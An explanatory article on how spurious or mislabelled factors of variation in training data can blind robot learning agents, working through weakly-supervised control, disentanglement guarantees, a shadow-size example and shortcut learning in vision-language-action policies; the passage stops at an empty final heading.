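# Spurious factors of variation in training data and how they blind learned agents to parts of the world

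## Factors of variation and the 2020 warning about blinded agents

A dataset for training a robot or other learned agent contains examples that differ in many ways. One camera image might show an object on the left with the lamp on, while the next shows it on the right in a dim room. Researchers call each property that differs across the observations a factor of variation. Usually only a few of these factors matter to the task, and part of training is teaching the agent to disregard the rest, such as lighting or table colour. Sometimes the agent also disregards a property that should affect what it does. Such a property is called a blind spot, and careless handling of the factors that don't matter can create one.

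### Agents, goals and demonstrations

In a simple example, a robot arm has to pick up the only block on a table and hold it at a given height, with a camera pointed at the tabletop. The block's starting position, the lighting and the colour of the tabletop change between attempts. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (Lee et al., 2020) trained agents on a similar simulated task, with five table colours and three object colours.

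An observation is what the agent receives at one moment, here a camera image. The policy is the function that picks an action, here a small movement of the arm, based on everything the agent has received so far. Reinforcement learning adds a reward, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a measure of the value of taking an action in a given state. Training then searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

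One reward function describes one task, so lifting the block to ten centimetres and lifting it to thirty would need two reward functions. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning avoids this by giving the policy a goal as a second input. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given observation s and goal g, and the reward depends on how close the agent comes to g. For the arm, g can be a photograph of the block at the desired height. The reward then needs a measure of how similar two photographs are. A photograph with the block at the right height but under the wrong lamp is a poor match pixel by pixel. Someone therefore has to decide which differences count, and that decision becomes part of the reward.

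In imitation learning, an agent learns without a reward. It learns a policy that replicates an expert's behaviour from recorded demonstrations, where the expert is often a person steering a robot arm. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the field in roughly these terms. Many vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, learn this way. A demonstration doesn't show which parts of the scene mattered to the expert. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an arm carrying a mug past a laptop and a person. From the recording alone, the agent could infer that it should stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or move in curves.

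An agent usually passes the image through an encoder, a network that turns the observation into a shorter list of numbers called the representation. The policy uses that list to choose actions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) explains that too much information in the representation can slow learning, while too little keeps the agent from reaching the best policy. For the arm, a good encoder drops the table colour and keeps the height of the block.

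Some encoders are designed to produce a disentangled representation, in which each number tracks only one factor. In the example from *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026), changing the pose in a picture of a face changes exactly one component and leaves the components for eye colour and hair length unchanged. An engineer who wants the agent to ignore lighting can then drop the lighting component, which is convenient if that component holds only lighting.

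### Relevant and spurious factors

Lee and colleagues write the factors as f₁, f₂ and so on, and assume that some fixed process turns their values into the observation. For the arm, f₁ might be the block's position on the table, f₂ its height, f₃ the brightness of the room and f₄ the table colour. A factor is relevant to a set of tasks if the right action or the reward in those tasks depends on it.

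The "or" is needed. The arm's reward depends only on the final height of the block, but the arm can't lift a block it can't find, so position is relevant too. Lee and colleagues, who sort factors by whether they matter to the goal, count the position of the robot's hand as task-irrelevant. That is right about the goal and wrong about the action. (It did no damage in their system, because the policy still received the whole image.)

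Brightness and table colour are spurious factors because they vary, or are labelled in the dataset, but don't themselves affect which action is right. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) formalises this by splitting the state of the world into two parts, s⁽¹⁾ and s⁽²⁾. If the reward and the next value of s⁽¹⁾ both depend only on the current s⁽¹⁾ and the action, then s⁽²⁾ can vary in any way without changing what the agent should do. The first part can still affect the second. For example, the block and arm belong to s⁽¹⁾, and a moving arm throws shadows that change the brightness, but brightness remains spurious.

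Whether table colour is spurious depends on the task. If the same arm had to sort blocks onto tables of matching colour, table colour would become relevant, even with the same images. A dataset that treats colour as noise suits the lifting task but would be a poor start for the sorting task.

### What people mean by "spurious"

The definition above is based on irrelevance, but other writers use "spurious" to describe a correlation. Suppose the person recording demonstrations did all the high lifts in the morning, in full sun, and all the low ones in the evening. Brightness then predicts which lift to make, though it has no bearing of its own on the right action. A policy that uses brightness as a shortcut for choosing the lift will match every demonstration but fail when someone asks for a high lift after dark.

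Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call features and their correlations with the labels spurious, roughly speaking, because they tend to change when the data shift. In one of their examples, networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

A correlation in the training data causes trouble when it comes from the recording schedule rather than the task. Lee and colleagues note that in their data, the positions of the gripper and the block correlate strongly while the arm is holding the block. That correlation isn't a fault, because it results from holding the block and will appear in any dataset.

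The irrelevance sense and the correlation sense are both common. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 machine-learning papers to find out why correlations were called spurious. In 44 percent of the papers, the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, and in 36 percent, that it is irrelevant to the task. Some papers included both objections, and in others the objection was that a correlation was harmful or that a human wouldn't use it. Only 12 papers used a causal definition, which is the one statisticians would expect. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself" and more often reflects what the developer or user wanted. Anyone preparing a dataset therefore needs to know the task, because the images alone are not enough to determine which factors are spurious.

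"Spurious" can also describe a label rather than a factor. Suppose people fill in a dataset's "height" column by looking at pairs of images and answering "in which image is the block higher?" The camera points down at a slant, so a block at the far edge of the table appears further up in the picture than one at the near edge, and a hurried labeller picks the far one. The column then records, in good part, distance from the camera. Height is a relevant factor here, but its label is spurious in the sense that it doesn't measure what it names. Collecting more answers from the same camera won't average this error away, as it might with random mistakes.

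The three senses are worth distinguishing because their remedies have little in common. If brightness varies independently of everything else, the agent needs at most some help ignoring it. Brightness that correlates with the right action requires new recordings without that correlation, and the height column needs relabelling. The phrase "spurious factor" fits the irrelevance sense best. In that sense, a spurious factor may or may not correlate with the right action, and any factor, spurious or not, can be badly labelled.

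### The warning

Lee and colleagues wanted a way to tell an agent what matters that took less effort than writing reward functions or recording demonstrations, so they had people compare images. People judged which of two images showed the door opened wider, the lighting brighter, or the robot closer to the door. Each answer is a weak label, meaning that it is easy to collect but gives only partial information. For factor k and images s₁ and s₂, the label equals 1 if fₖ(s₁) < fₖ(s₂) and 0 otherwise, so it gives the order of the two values but not their size. The user also lists which factors are relevant. The method learns a disentangled representation from the labels, then uses the components on the user's list to set practice goals and compute rewards. The resulting agents learned faster than agents trained with earlier goal-conditioned methods, particularly where lighting and appearance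 varied.

The warning appears after the conclusion, under the heading "Broader Impact". It concerns misspecified factors of variation. Lee and colleagues write that if some factors are ignored, the agent may take longer to solve certain tasks. They consider it worse if "spurious factors of variation are added to the dataset", because the agent "may be 'blinded' to parts of the world" and its performance may suffer. They leave automatic discovery of "these spurious weak labels" to future work.

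The whole warning is five sentences long. The paper has no experiment on blinding and doesn't explain how it would happen. The warning is a little puzzling if "spurious" means irrelevant. Lighting is a very clear example of an irrelevant factor, and Lee and colleagues included lighting labels in several of their datasets. The agents did well with those labels, and also when the researchers left out the labels for lighting and hand position. So adding a label for an irrelevant factor doesn't by itself blind an agent, at least when the user doesn't list that factor as one that matters.

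Something else has to go wrong, and the paragraph just before the warning suggests what. It describes the supervision that people provide as "invariance to certain factors", meaning that an output stays the same when those factors change. Invariance to brightness is useful in an arm, but if a component called "brightness" also carries some of the block's height, an arm that is invariant to that component loses information it needs. The wording also shifts from spurious "factors" to spurious "labels" within three sentences, so the warning may be about bad labels, or about both. It seems safest to read it as covering any case in which the dataset is wrong about what varies or what can be ignored, and the agent loses something relevant as a result.

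The milder half of the warning may understate the problem, because the reported test left out labels only for irrelevant factors. If block height had no label and wasn't on the user's list, an agent rewarded on the remaining factors would have no particular reason to lift anything, and more training time wouldn't obviously help. The paper elsewhere presents its approach as a protection against "accidentally discarding salient state dimensions", but it can protect against this only as far as the user's list is right.

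### Who decides what matters

A weak label gives the order of two images along a factor, and a relevance label marks whether that factor matters to the task. In 2020, people could provide both. Lee and colleagues generated most of their images in a simulator, where the factor values are known, but they also took 1,285 photographs of a real arm with five blocks and had a person label the block positions. The user supplied the relevance labels, which Lee and colleagues concede may require expertise to choose.

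By 2025 a language model could choose which parts of the input mattered. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written instruction and a description of the robot and its surroundings, and asked it for a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each of the 19 numbers that describe the arm, the table, the laptop and the person. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros for everything else, which is irrelevant. Deleting the numbers marked zero could lose useful input if the mask was wrong, so Hwang and colleagues preferred a softer way of applying it.

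Policies that work from camera images have comparable aids. *Mask World Model* (2026) lists several, including methods that prune the image input to fit the instruction and methods that supply the policy with masks from an outside system. Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, are natural candidates for producing such masks. Automation saves a great deal of labour, but it also means that a relevance judgement can enter the training data with every demonstration without anyone having looked at it.

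### How a blind spot arises, and what becomes of the information

A blind spot can start when a person or a model wrongly labels a needed factor irrelevant, and training makes the agent invariant to it. It can also start when a spurious factor predicts the right action so reliably throughout the training data that the agent never has to use the relevant one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model? (2026)* reports an example of the second case in OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy that follows the instruction when it is the only cue to the task but ignores it when the layout of the scene reveals the task.

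Either way, the missing information may be in one of two conditions. It may be lost, meaning that it can no longer be recovered from the representation. If the policy receives only the representation Z, nothing it computes from Z can contain more information about the block's height than Z does. The data-processing inequality, set out in *Observations Meet Actions* (2025), expresses this as I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), where X is the height, Y is anything the policy computes from Z, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

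Information can be present in an agent's representation without affecting what the agent does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues found this in two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026). They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object. A linear classifier could identify the newly named object from the models' internal representations almost perfectly, yet in simulation the two policies went for the old object in 86.5 and 96.5 percent of trials. Someone watching only the robot arm couldn't have told whether the encoder had kept the new object's name or dropped it.

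## How a labelled factor can remove needed information from goals and rewards

The agents in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* use two representations of each camera image. A short code, with one number for each labelled factor, supplies the goals and rewards. The policy chooses movements using a separate, much longer code. The short code can lose a relevant factor that the long code still holds, in which case the policy receives information about that factor but the goals and rewards don't depend on it. Whether this happens depends on how training produces the short code.

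### From comparisons to a short code

Lee and colleagues' method, weakly-supervised control, starts from a small set of 256 or 512 images, combined into pairs. Each pair has K weak labels, one for each labelled factor. Three networks learn from these pairs. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the scheme, which Lee and colleagues adapted to images of robots.

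The generator turns K random numbers, z₁ to z_K, into an image. Each number comes independently from a standard normal distribution. Two sets of numbers give two images, and in Shu and colleagues' version the label for factor k then records which set had the larger zₖ. The discriminator receives a pair of images with its labels and estimates whether the pair came from the dataset. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer separate generated pairs from real ones. To get that far, the generator has to produce plausible images, and a larger zₖ has to produce an image with more of factor k, because the real labels follow that rule. (In the formula that Lee and colleagues print, every generated pair carries the label zero. That would leave nothing to connect zₖ with factor k, so it is presumably a slip, since their trained codes do follow the factors.)

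The encoder, written e, learns to recover the numbers from a generated image. Lee and colleagues then discard the other two networks and keep the encoder fixed. It outputs exactly K numbers, none of them reserved for an unlabelled property. If such a property varies in the images, it either shares one of the K numbers with a labelled property or is missing from the output.

The user's relevance labels form a list I of the factors that matter. In the basic lifting task, the labelled factors were the sideways position and height of both the robot's hand and the block, but the list contained only the block's two coordinates. The notation e_I(s) means only the numbers for the factors on the list.

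### Goals and rewards from the same numbers

While it trains, the agent gets no reward from outside and sets its own goals. For each number on the list, the method finds the smallest and largest value that the encoder gives to any image in the dataset. It then draws a goal z_g uniformly between those limits, or encodes an image from an earlier attempt. After each movement the agent receives the reward

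r = −‖e_I(s′) − z_g‖²,

where s′ is the new image. This is minus the squared distance between the listed numbers and the goal. The method also stores movements again under different goals and recomputes the reward, so an attempt at 30 centimetres that stopped at 10 can still serve as practice for 10. At test time someone shows the agent a photograph of the goal. The encoder turns it into z_g, and the policy π(a | s, z_g) receives only the listed numbers.

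The desired height is therefore both a number in the goal and a term in the reward, and both come from the same encoder. If the listed numbers don't change with height, more practice can't supply the missing information.

Even an encoder that responds properly may weigh height unevenly, because the labels give only an order while the reward measures a distance. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the learned code was suitable for measuring distances. Lee and colleagues answered that graded distance rewards had trained agents better than all-or-nothing ones, which is useful evidence but doesn't settle the question. The spacing of heights in the code comes from the normal distribution. A generator that reproduces the dataset has to give common heights a large share of that distribution and rare heights a small one. If half the images show the block below 5 centimetres and half show it between 5 and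 30, the lowest 5 centimetres take up as much of the distribution as the remaining 25. A centimetre near the table then tends to affect the reward far more than a centimetre higher up, even though every label is correct.

### What ranking labels guarantee

Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. The number for height has *consistency* if the block stays at the same height whenever that number stays the same, whatever the other numbers do. It has *restrictiveness* if changing that number alone changes nothing in the image except height. In symbols, consistency for factor i requires

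E‖fᵢ(G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)) − fᵢ(G(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ))‖² = 0,

where G is the generator, and z₋ᵢ and z′₋ᵢ are two independent draws of the remaining numbers for the same zᵢ. A number disentangles its factor when it has both properties. Shu and colleagues define matching properties for the encoder.

They prove that ranking labels for one factor ensure consistency for that factor if the generated pairs and labels follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones. These labels don't ensure restrictiveness. The three factors in their counterexample are an angle and the two coordinates of a point chosen uniformly at random from a disc. A generator could rotate the point about the disc's centre by the angle before producing the image. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of points, so the images still have the right distribution and the angle labels are all correct. But changing the generator's angle input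 also moves the point.

Labelling the other factors too stops the number for the angle from moving the point, because each coordinate of the point then depends only on its own number. Ranking labels for every factor therefore give full disentanglement, a guarantee that Lee and colleagues cite as holding "under mild assumptions".

Shu and colleagues set out those assumptions in an appendix. Each factor must be recoverable from the image, and small changes in continuous factors must produce small changes in the image. Continuous factors must also have a joint probability density, so their combinations fill a region instead of lying on a line. Finally, the region must be "zig-zag connected", meaning that it must be possible to get from any combination to any other by changing one factor, or one group of factors, at a time, without passing through an impossible combination.

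Suppose that two of the labelled factors are the height of the block and the size of its shadow, under a single fixed lamp. A higher block is nearer the lamp and casts a larger shadow, so shadow size is a function of height. The possible combinations of the two therefore form a curve. A curve has no area, so the two factors have no joint density and the assumption fails.

The proof depends on that density. If two combinations shared a code number but differed in the factor, each would have a small region of positive volume around it, and some pairs drawn from those regions would contradict the ranking. A curve contains no such regions. Changing height and shadow one at a time would also leave the curve, so the idea behind the zig-zag condition fails too.

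Ordinary correlation is less severe, because combinations that form a band around the curve fill an area. But the generator in Lee and colleagues' method draws its numbers independently, so the labels for any two factors agree in half the generated pairs. If two factors rise and fall together in the dataset, their real labels agree more than half the time, and the labels for height and shadow always agree. No generator of this kind can match such pairs exactly, and the proof covers only exact matches.

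### The shadow-size example

The following example uses invented numbers. At first, the dataset has labels for two factors that vary independently, the block's sideways position and its height. The shadow is unlabelled, which does no harm because a large shadow is part of how a raised block looks. Then someone adds a "shadow size" column. The user leaves this new factor off the list I because shadows seem to belong with lighting.

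The code now has three numbers for images that vary in only two ways. In every pair, the image with the higher block also has the larger shadow, so the height and shadow labels are always the same. The labels would fit just as well if the encoder swapped the height and shadow numbers, so the data don't determine which of the two will track the block's height. Suppose the shadow number does, and the height number stays constant.

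The goal is a block at position 0.2 and height 0.3, in metres. The code also uses metres. The table compares the rewards for three ways of ending an attempt.

| Final position and height | True distance from the goal | Reward if the height number follows height | Reward if only the shadow number does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.3 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |

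With the faulty code, a block on the table earns the same reward as a block at exactly the right height. In the last row, an arm that lifts the block properly but drifts five centimetres sideways earns less than an arm that leaves it on the table. Lifting makes drift more likely, so training would tend to discourage lifting.

A real encoder would more likely split height between the two numbers. If the height number moved by a fifth of the true change, the penalty for leaving the block on the table would shrink from 0.09 to 0.0036. The reward would still favour lifting, but a sideways error of six centimetres would be penalised as much as not lifting at all.

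Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, measured how readily learned codes mix correlated factors. In one set of images showing simple three-dimensional scenes, they made object size correlate with viewing angle. They then scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the codes. At the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38, while the median for the other pairs was 0.09. Without the correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller in their other image sets, such as pictures of a robot arm, where the scores were 0.20 against 0.16.

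Träuble and colleagues also prove that a model whose code numbers are independent by design can reproduce correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the factors. The models in the comparison above learned without labels, so their scores don't apply directly to ranking labels. When the models instead learned from pairs of images that differed in a single factor, their codes separated the factors much better, often perfectly. No such pair exists for height and shadow size while the lamp stays where it is.

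Lee and colleagues' own lifting data contain something close to the shadow example. The block is on the table in 80 percent of the images and in the gripper in the rest, so a raised block is always where the gripper is, and the gripper's height is a labelled factor that isn't on the list. The labels for the block's height are also less informative than they look, because in about 64 percent of random pairs the block lies on the table in both images and there is no height difference to rank.

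In the version of the task with changing lights and colours, the number for the block's height was the least accurate. With 1,024 labels, its correlation with the true height was 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the block's sideways position and 0.97 for brightness. Lee and colleagues don't report whether the number for the hand had captured some of the information about the block's height, and the shortage of raised blocks could explain the low figure by itself. Agents using the imperfect code still learned faster than those using the earlier methods.

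### Where the arm is blind

In the shadow example, the policy may still be able to detect the block's height from camera images of the arm. In Lee and colleagues' design, the policy and the critic (a network that estimates future reward) take as input a 256-number code from a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. The goals and rewards don't use this code. The autoencoder learns without factor labels, so adding a shadow column doesn't change it. Its code may well keep the block's height, though learning to reconstruct 48-by-48-pixel images doesn't guarantee that.

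The effect of a missing factor depends on whether it is missing from the reward or from the policy's input. If the reward omits height, lifting the block earns the arm nothing, even though the policy can observe the block and can receive the desired height as part of its goal. If the policy's input omits height, the arm might be rewarded for lifting, but the policy can't determine how high it has lifted the block.

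Height can also be missing from the goals alone. Even a perfect reward is then not enough, because the policy has no information about which height to aim for. Suppose that half the goals call for a height of 0.1 and half for 0.3. Under a squared-distance reward, a policy that can't tell these goals apart does best by aiming for 0.2 every time, which an observer might well mistake for poor control.

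*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires a goal code to keep enough information for the best possible policy and to discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. The faulty code in the shadow example discards the lighting, as it should, but doesn't keep enough information for the best policy. A test that only checks whether changes in lighting disturb the agent would miss this fault.

In weakly-supervised control, height disappears from both the goals and the reward, because both use e_I. Losing it from the goals may do more harm. Lee and colleagues tested a variant that used the short code for rewards but drew its goals from an autoencoder's code. This helped only slightly, and only on harder tasks, so most of the method's advantage came from choosing goals in the short code. An agent that never sets itself a target height has little reason to lift anything, so its stored experience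 will contain few lifts to learn from. However, the experiment used a working code, so it shows how useful good goals are but only suggests how harmful bad ones would be.

### When the policy reads only the selected factors

Some designs have no second code. Qian, You and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm to push cups to chosen positions on a table. Their encoder describes a cup with 100 numbers: 49 for shape, 49 for colour and 2 for position. The reward and the policy use only the position numbers. The reward is the distance between the cup's current and desired positions, and the policy's only input is those two positions, four numbers in all.

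Qian and colleagues deliberately removed the arm's own pose from that input. They blended each training image with a picture of the robot in a random pose, so that the encoder would learn to describe the cup regardless of the arm. In simulation, the pushing policy succeeded in about 85 percent of attempts with familiar cups, close to the 89 percent of a policy that received the true coordinates. Without the blending, it never succeeded, because the different arm poses disturbed the code for the cup.

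The same design would be a poor choice for lifting. The position code has two numbers, for horizontal and vertical shifts in the picture, and no separate number for height. A raised cup and a cup farther back on the table could therefore produce the same code. If they did, the policy could not distinguish them, and changing the reward would not help, because the height information would be lost. In weakly-supervised control, that information may be present but unused. Qian and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that tasks requiring attention to the body's movement as well as the object would need the arm's pose back in the code.

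Recent robot policies often take points in space as input, and here too a person or a model has to choose what the policy receives. In *Point Policy* (2025), a person marks the relevant objects on a single video frame, and the policy receives three-dimensional points on those objects and on the robot. *Point Bridge* (2026) uses a vision-language model to pick out the relevant objects from the first image of the scene and a written task description. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) does much the same for five-fingered robot hands.

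An object that the model misses gets no points, and neither does an obstacle that someone puts on the table after the first image. *Point Policy* and *Dexterous Point Policy* learn from videos of people, without a reward, so a wrong judgement about what is relevant harms the policy through its input.

A relevance label can correctly pick out a mug and still leave the policy with too little information about its handle. *AFFORD2ACT* (2025) compares several ways of choosing points while keeping the policy and the number of points fixed. Points on the part of the object that the task calls for, such as the handle or rim of a mug, gave better results than points spread over the whole object.

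### Three labelling errors

The 2020 warning was about spurious factors that someone adds to the dataset. A person preparing labels for weakly-supervised control could make at least three different mistakes, and each affects the algorithm differently.

**Leaving a relevant factor off the list.** Here the labels are good and the encoder produces a usable number for height, but the user lists only sideways position. Neither the reward nor the goals then involve height, so the arm gets no reward for lifting. In effect, the list defines the tasks. Lee and colleagues told reviewers that an agent will learn to move its hand if its list contains only the hand's position, and to move the blue and red objects if its list contains their positions.

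One reviewer thought the paper's main weakness was that a user has to decide in advance which properties will be useful. Another complained that the paper explained the choice of factors only in an appendix. A third asked whether the method would work at all if the user listed no factors. Under the formula, an empty list leaves no numbers to compare, so every outcome earns a reward of zero.

At least this mistake is easy to find, because anyone who knows the task can read the list and see that height is missing.

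If an irrelevant factor such as brightness is on the list, the agent will set itself goals such as "block at 0.2, room dim". In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the lighting changes only at the start of an attempt, so the arm can't change it. The reward then includes a penalty for the wrong brightness that is the same whatever the arm does. This penalty doesn't change which movement is best, but it may make that movement harder to learn.

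Factors that the agent can influence are more troublesome. When a reviewer asked what would happen if the list included colour, Lee and colleagues answered that the agent would try to change the colour of its surroundings, for instance by turning on coloured lights or painting objects. An arm meant to lift a block would then have a second goal that competed with lifting it.

Adding shadow size to the list would protect the arm from the fault in the shadow example, because height would count in the reward whichever of the two numbers encoded it. But the method draws each number in a goal separately, so some goals would combine a height of 0.3 with the shadow of a block on the table. If both numbers followed height equally well, the best response to such a goal would be to stop halfway, at 0.15. A photograph of a real goal would never show this combination, so the problem would arise only during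 practice.

**An excluded factor can absorb a relevant one.** In the shadow example, the list looks correct because it includes height and leaves out shadow size, as the user intended. Every comparison in the dataset is also accurate. You can only see the mistake by checking what changes the encoder's numbers.

This case fits the wording of the warning best, because the arm had a usable code for height before anyone added the shadow column, and adding the column could make it lose that code. The fault also depends on having both a new label and an exclusion, which helps explain why lighting labels did no harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments. They drew brightness independently of the block's position, so there was no particular reason for the brightness number to carry information about that position.

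No experiment backs this warning. It is an argument from how the method works, and its weakest step is the absorption. When two labelled factors always move together, the theorem no longer rules absorption out, but training may still produce an encoder with height in the right place. A fairly easy test in the simulated lifting task could add a shadow column, retrain the encoder several times from different starting points, and count how often the height number stops following the block.

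## How a correlated factor leads an agent to ignore what it needs

An agent can also develop a blind spot when nobody has declared anything irrelevant. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations with written instructions, and every recording that shows a drawer comes with the instruction "open the drawer". The instruction determines which movement is right, but the robot can match every demonstration by looking only at the picture, because the picture already predicts the instruction. Training therefore does little to teach the robot to use the instruction, and it may open the drawer even when someone asks for the cup next to it.

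### What an instruction adds to the image

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive an upper limit on what a policy gains from the instruction once it has the image. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v) is the amount by which reading the instruction then reduces uncertainty about the action. There are two ways to write it:

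I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).

The last term can't be negative, so dropping it gives

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

This matters because of how imitation learning scores a policy. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ) over the demonstrations, and the lowest value any policy can reach is H(a | v, ℓ). The best policy without access to the instruction reaches H(a | v). The gap between the two is I(a; ℓ | v), so ignoring the instruction never costs more than H(ℓ | v). (Many current policies generate movements by diffusion and minimise a different loss, so for them the result is a guide and not an exact statement.)

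Suppose a scene comes with "open the drawer" in 95 percent of its recordings and with "pick up the cup" in the other 5 percent. Then

H(ℓ | v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

With only two possible instructions, reading the instruction saves at most about 0.29 bits per example, compared with one bit if the two were equally common. If nine rare instructions shared the 5 percent equally, the limit would be about 0.44 bits.

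The actual saving is often smaller because the bound drops the term H(ℓ | v, a). If both tasks begin with the same reach across the table, the early movements don't reveal which instruction was given. H(ℓ | v, a) then equals H(ℓ | v), so the saving on those frames is zero.

But a small saving isn't zero, so the bound doesn't prove that training will miss it. Xu and colleagues argue that a policy that ignores language is simpler, so training from random starting weights tends to find it first. This is plausible but hasn't been proved. It is consistent with the results of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, which succeeded in 94.2 percent of trials on the simulated LIBERO benchmark and in none on a version that moves the objects or names a different one.

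Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to how robot data is collected, with hundreds of images sharing one instruction. But long recordings alone wouldn't cause it. If demonstrators recorded the same starting scene under several instructions, H(ℓ | v) would be high at the start of each recording, however many images followed. Someone preparing a dataset should therefore count how often similar scenes come with different instructions.

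### Datasets that tie each task to a viewpoint

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, tables and short list of tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings. Most parts contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one part, so a policy can infer a good deal about the task from how the laboratory looks. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead, which was a task from a different part of the data.

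To measure how strongly such a dataset ties the two together, let u be the relevant factor, such as the object's position and the matching instruction, and v a spurious one, such as the camera's viewpoint. The dataset consists of two equally large sub-datasets with no value of u or v in common. Within each, u and v are independent. Xing and colleagues use the normalised mutual information

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

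which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording belongs to and nothing more about u, so I(u, v) is exactly one bit. The entropy of u consists of that same bit plus the average entropy within the sub-datasets, H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and likewise for v. Substituting gives

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

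If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is two bits, so C is 8 and the result is 1/3.

The formula treats both kinds of variety the same, but their effects differ. The last column of the table gives H(u | v), the most a policy could gain by attending to the relevant factor when it already has access to the viewpoint.

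| Contents of each sub-dataset | C | Ī(u, v) | H(u \| v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 position, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 4 positions, 4 viewpoints | 8 | 1/3 | 2 bits |
| 1 position, 16 viewpoints | 8 | 1/3 | 0 bits |

In all three cases the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty. Extra positions help because the policy has to detect which of the four applies. Extra viewpoints leave the relevant factor as redundant as before, so any benefit from them must have another cause. For example, it may be harder for a network to link sixteen views to one position than to link a single view to it.

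Xing and colleagues also derive a bound for sub-datasets that share some values. The bound falls to zero when they share every value, but the proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints. The first uses position A and viewpoint A each 99 percent of the time, independently, and the second uses position B and viewpoint B just as often. The bound gives 0, but the true value of Ī is about 0.86, so a few recordings from the other laboratory's camera won't break the correlation.

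When image and instruction predict each other perfectly, each is as redundant as the other, so redundancy alone doesn't determine which one a policy will rely on. Xing and colleagues suggest that the policy relies on the factor whose values differ more. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to its covariance with the action, and scaling up a factor's values increases that covariance. Across Open X-Embodiment, images from different laboratories differ more than the instructions do, which would favour reliance on the images.

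### Testing the effect of variety

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, with a simulated arm that had to put a bowl on a red plate. The ten tasks differed in where the bowl started, and each had a matching instruction. Each training set paired one range of viewpoints with one set of bowl positions, and a second range with a second set. The tests reversed the pairing, so a policy that had learned to use the viewpoint as a shortcut would reach for the wrong place. The team counted successes and also had people watch every video and score it 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

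The researchers trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives no language; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. Widening the viewpoint ranges or moving the two ranges closer together reduced the shortcut in all three. With enough of either change, policies that had always failed under the reversed pairing sometimes succeeded. The shortcut faded before successes appeared, so a policy with a success rate of zero may already have stopped going to the wrong place.

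More bowl positions helped the two policies that take language instructions but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues think that without an instruction, Diffusion Policy couldn't tell which part of the picture mattered. They chose the viewpoint settings separately for each policy, to cover the range where its behaviour changed. The experiments therefore show which changes help, but they don't show how much variety a new dataset needs or how the three policies rank.

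Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own. This made the dataset more diverse by a simple count of viewpoints, but MiniVLA's success under new pairings of viewpoint and task dropped to zero. When two viewpoints cover five equally common tasks each, the policy still needs another log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information to identify the task, whereas with one viewpoint per task, the viewpoint alone is enough.

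The same thing happens by accident in real datasets. In a sub-dataset from a Berkeley laboratory, people moving around changed the background at about the same times as the robot's task changed. In another, Language Table, the images form separate clusters because the lighting changed only occasionally, but these clusters don't create a shortcut because the lighting changed independently of the task.

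### A third object as a bridge

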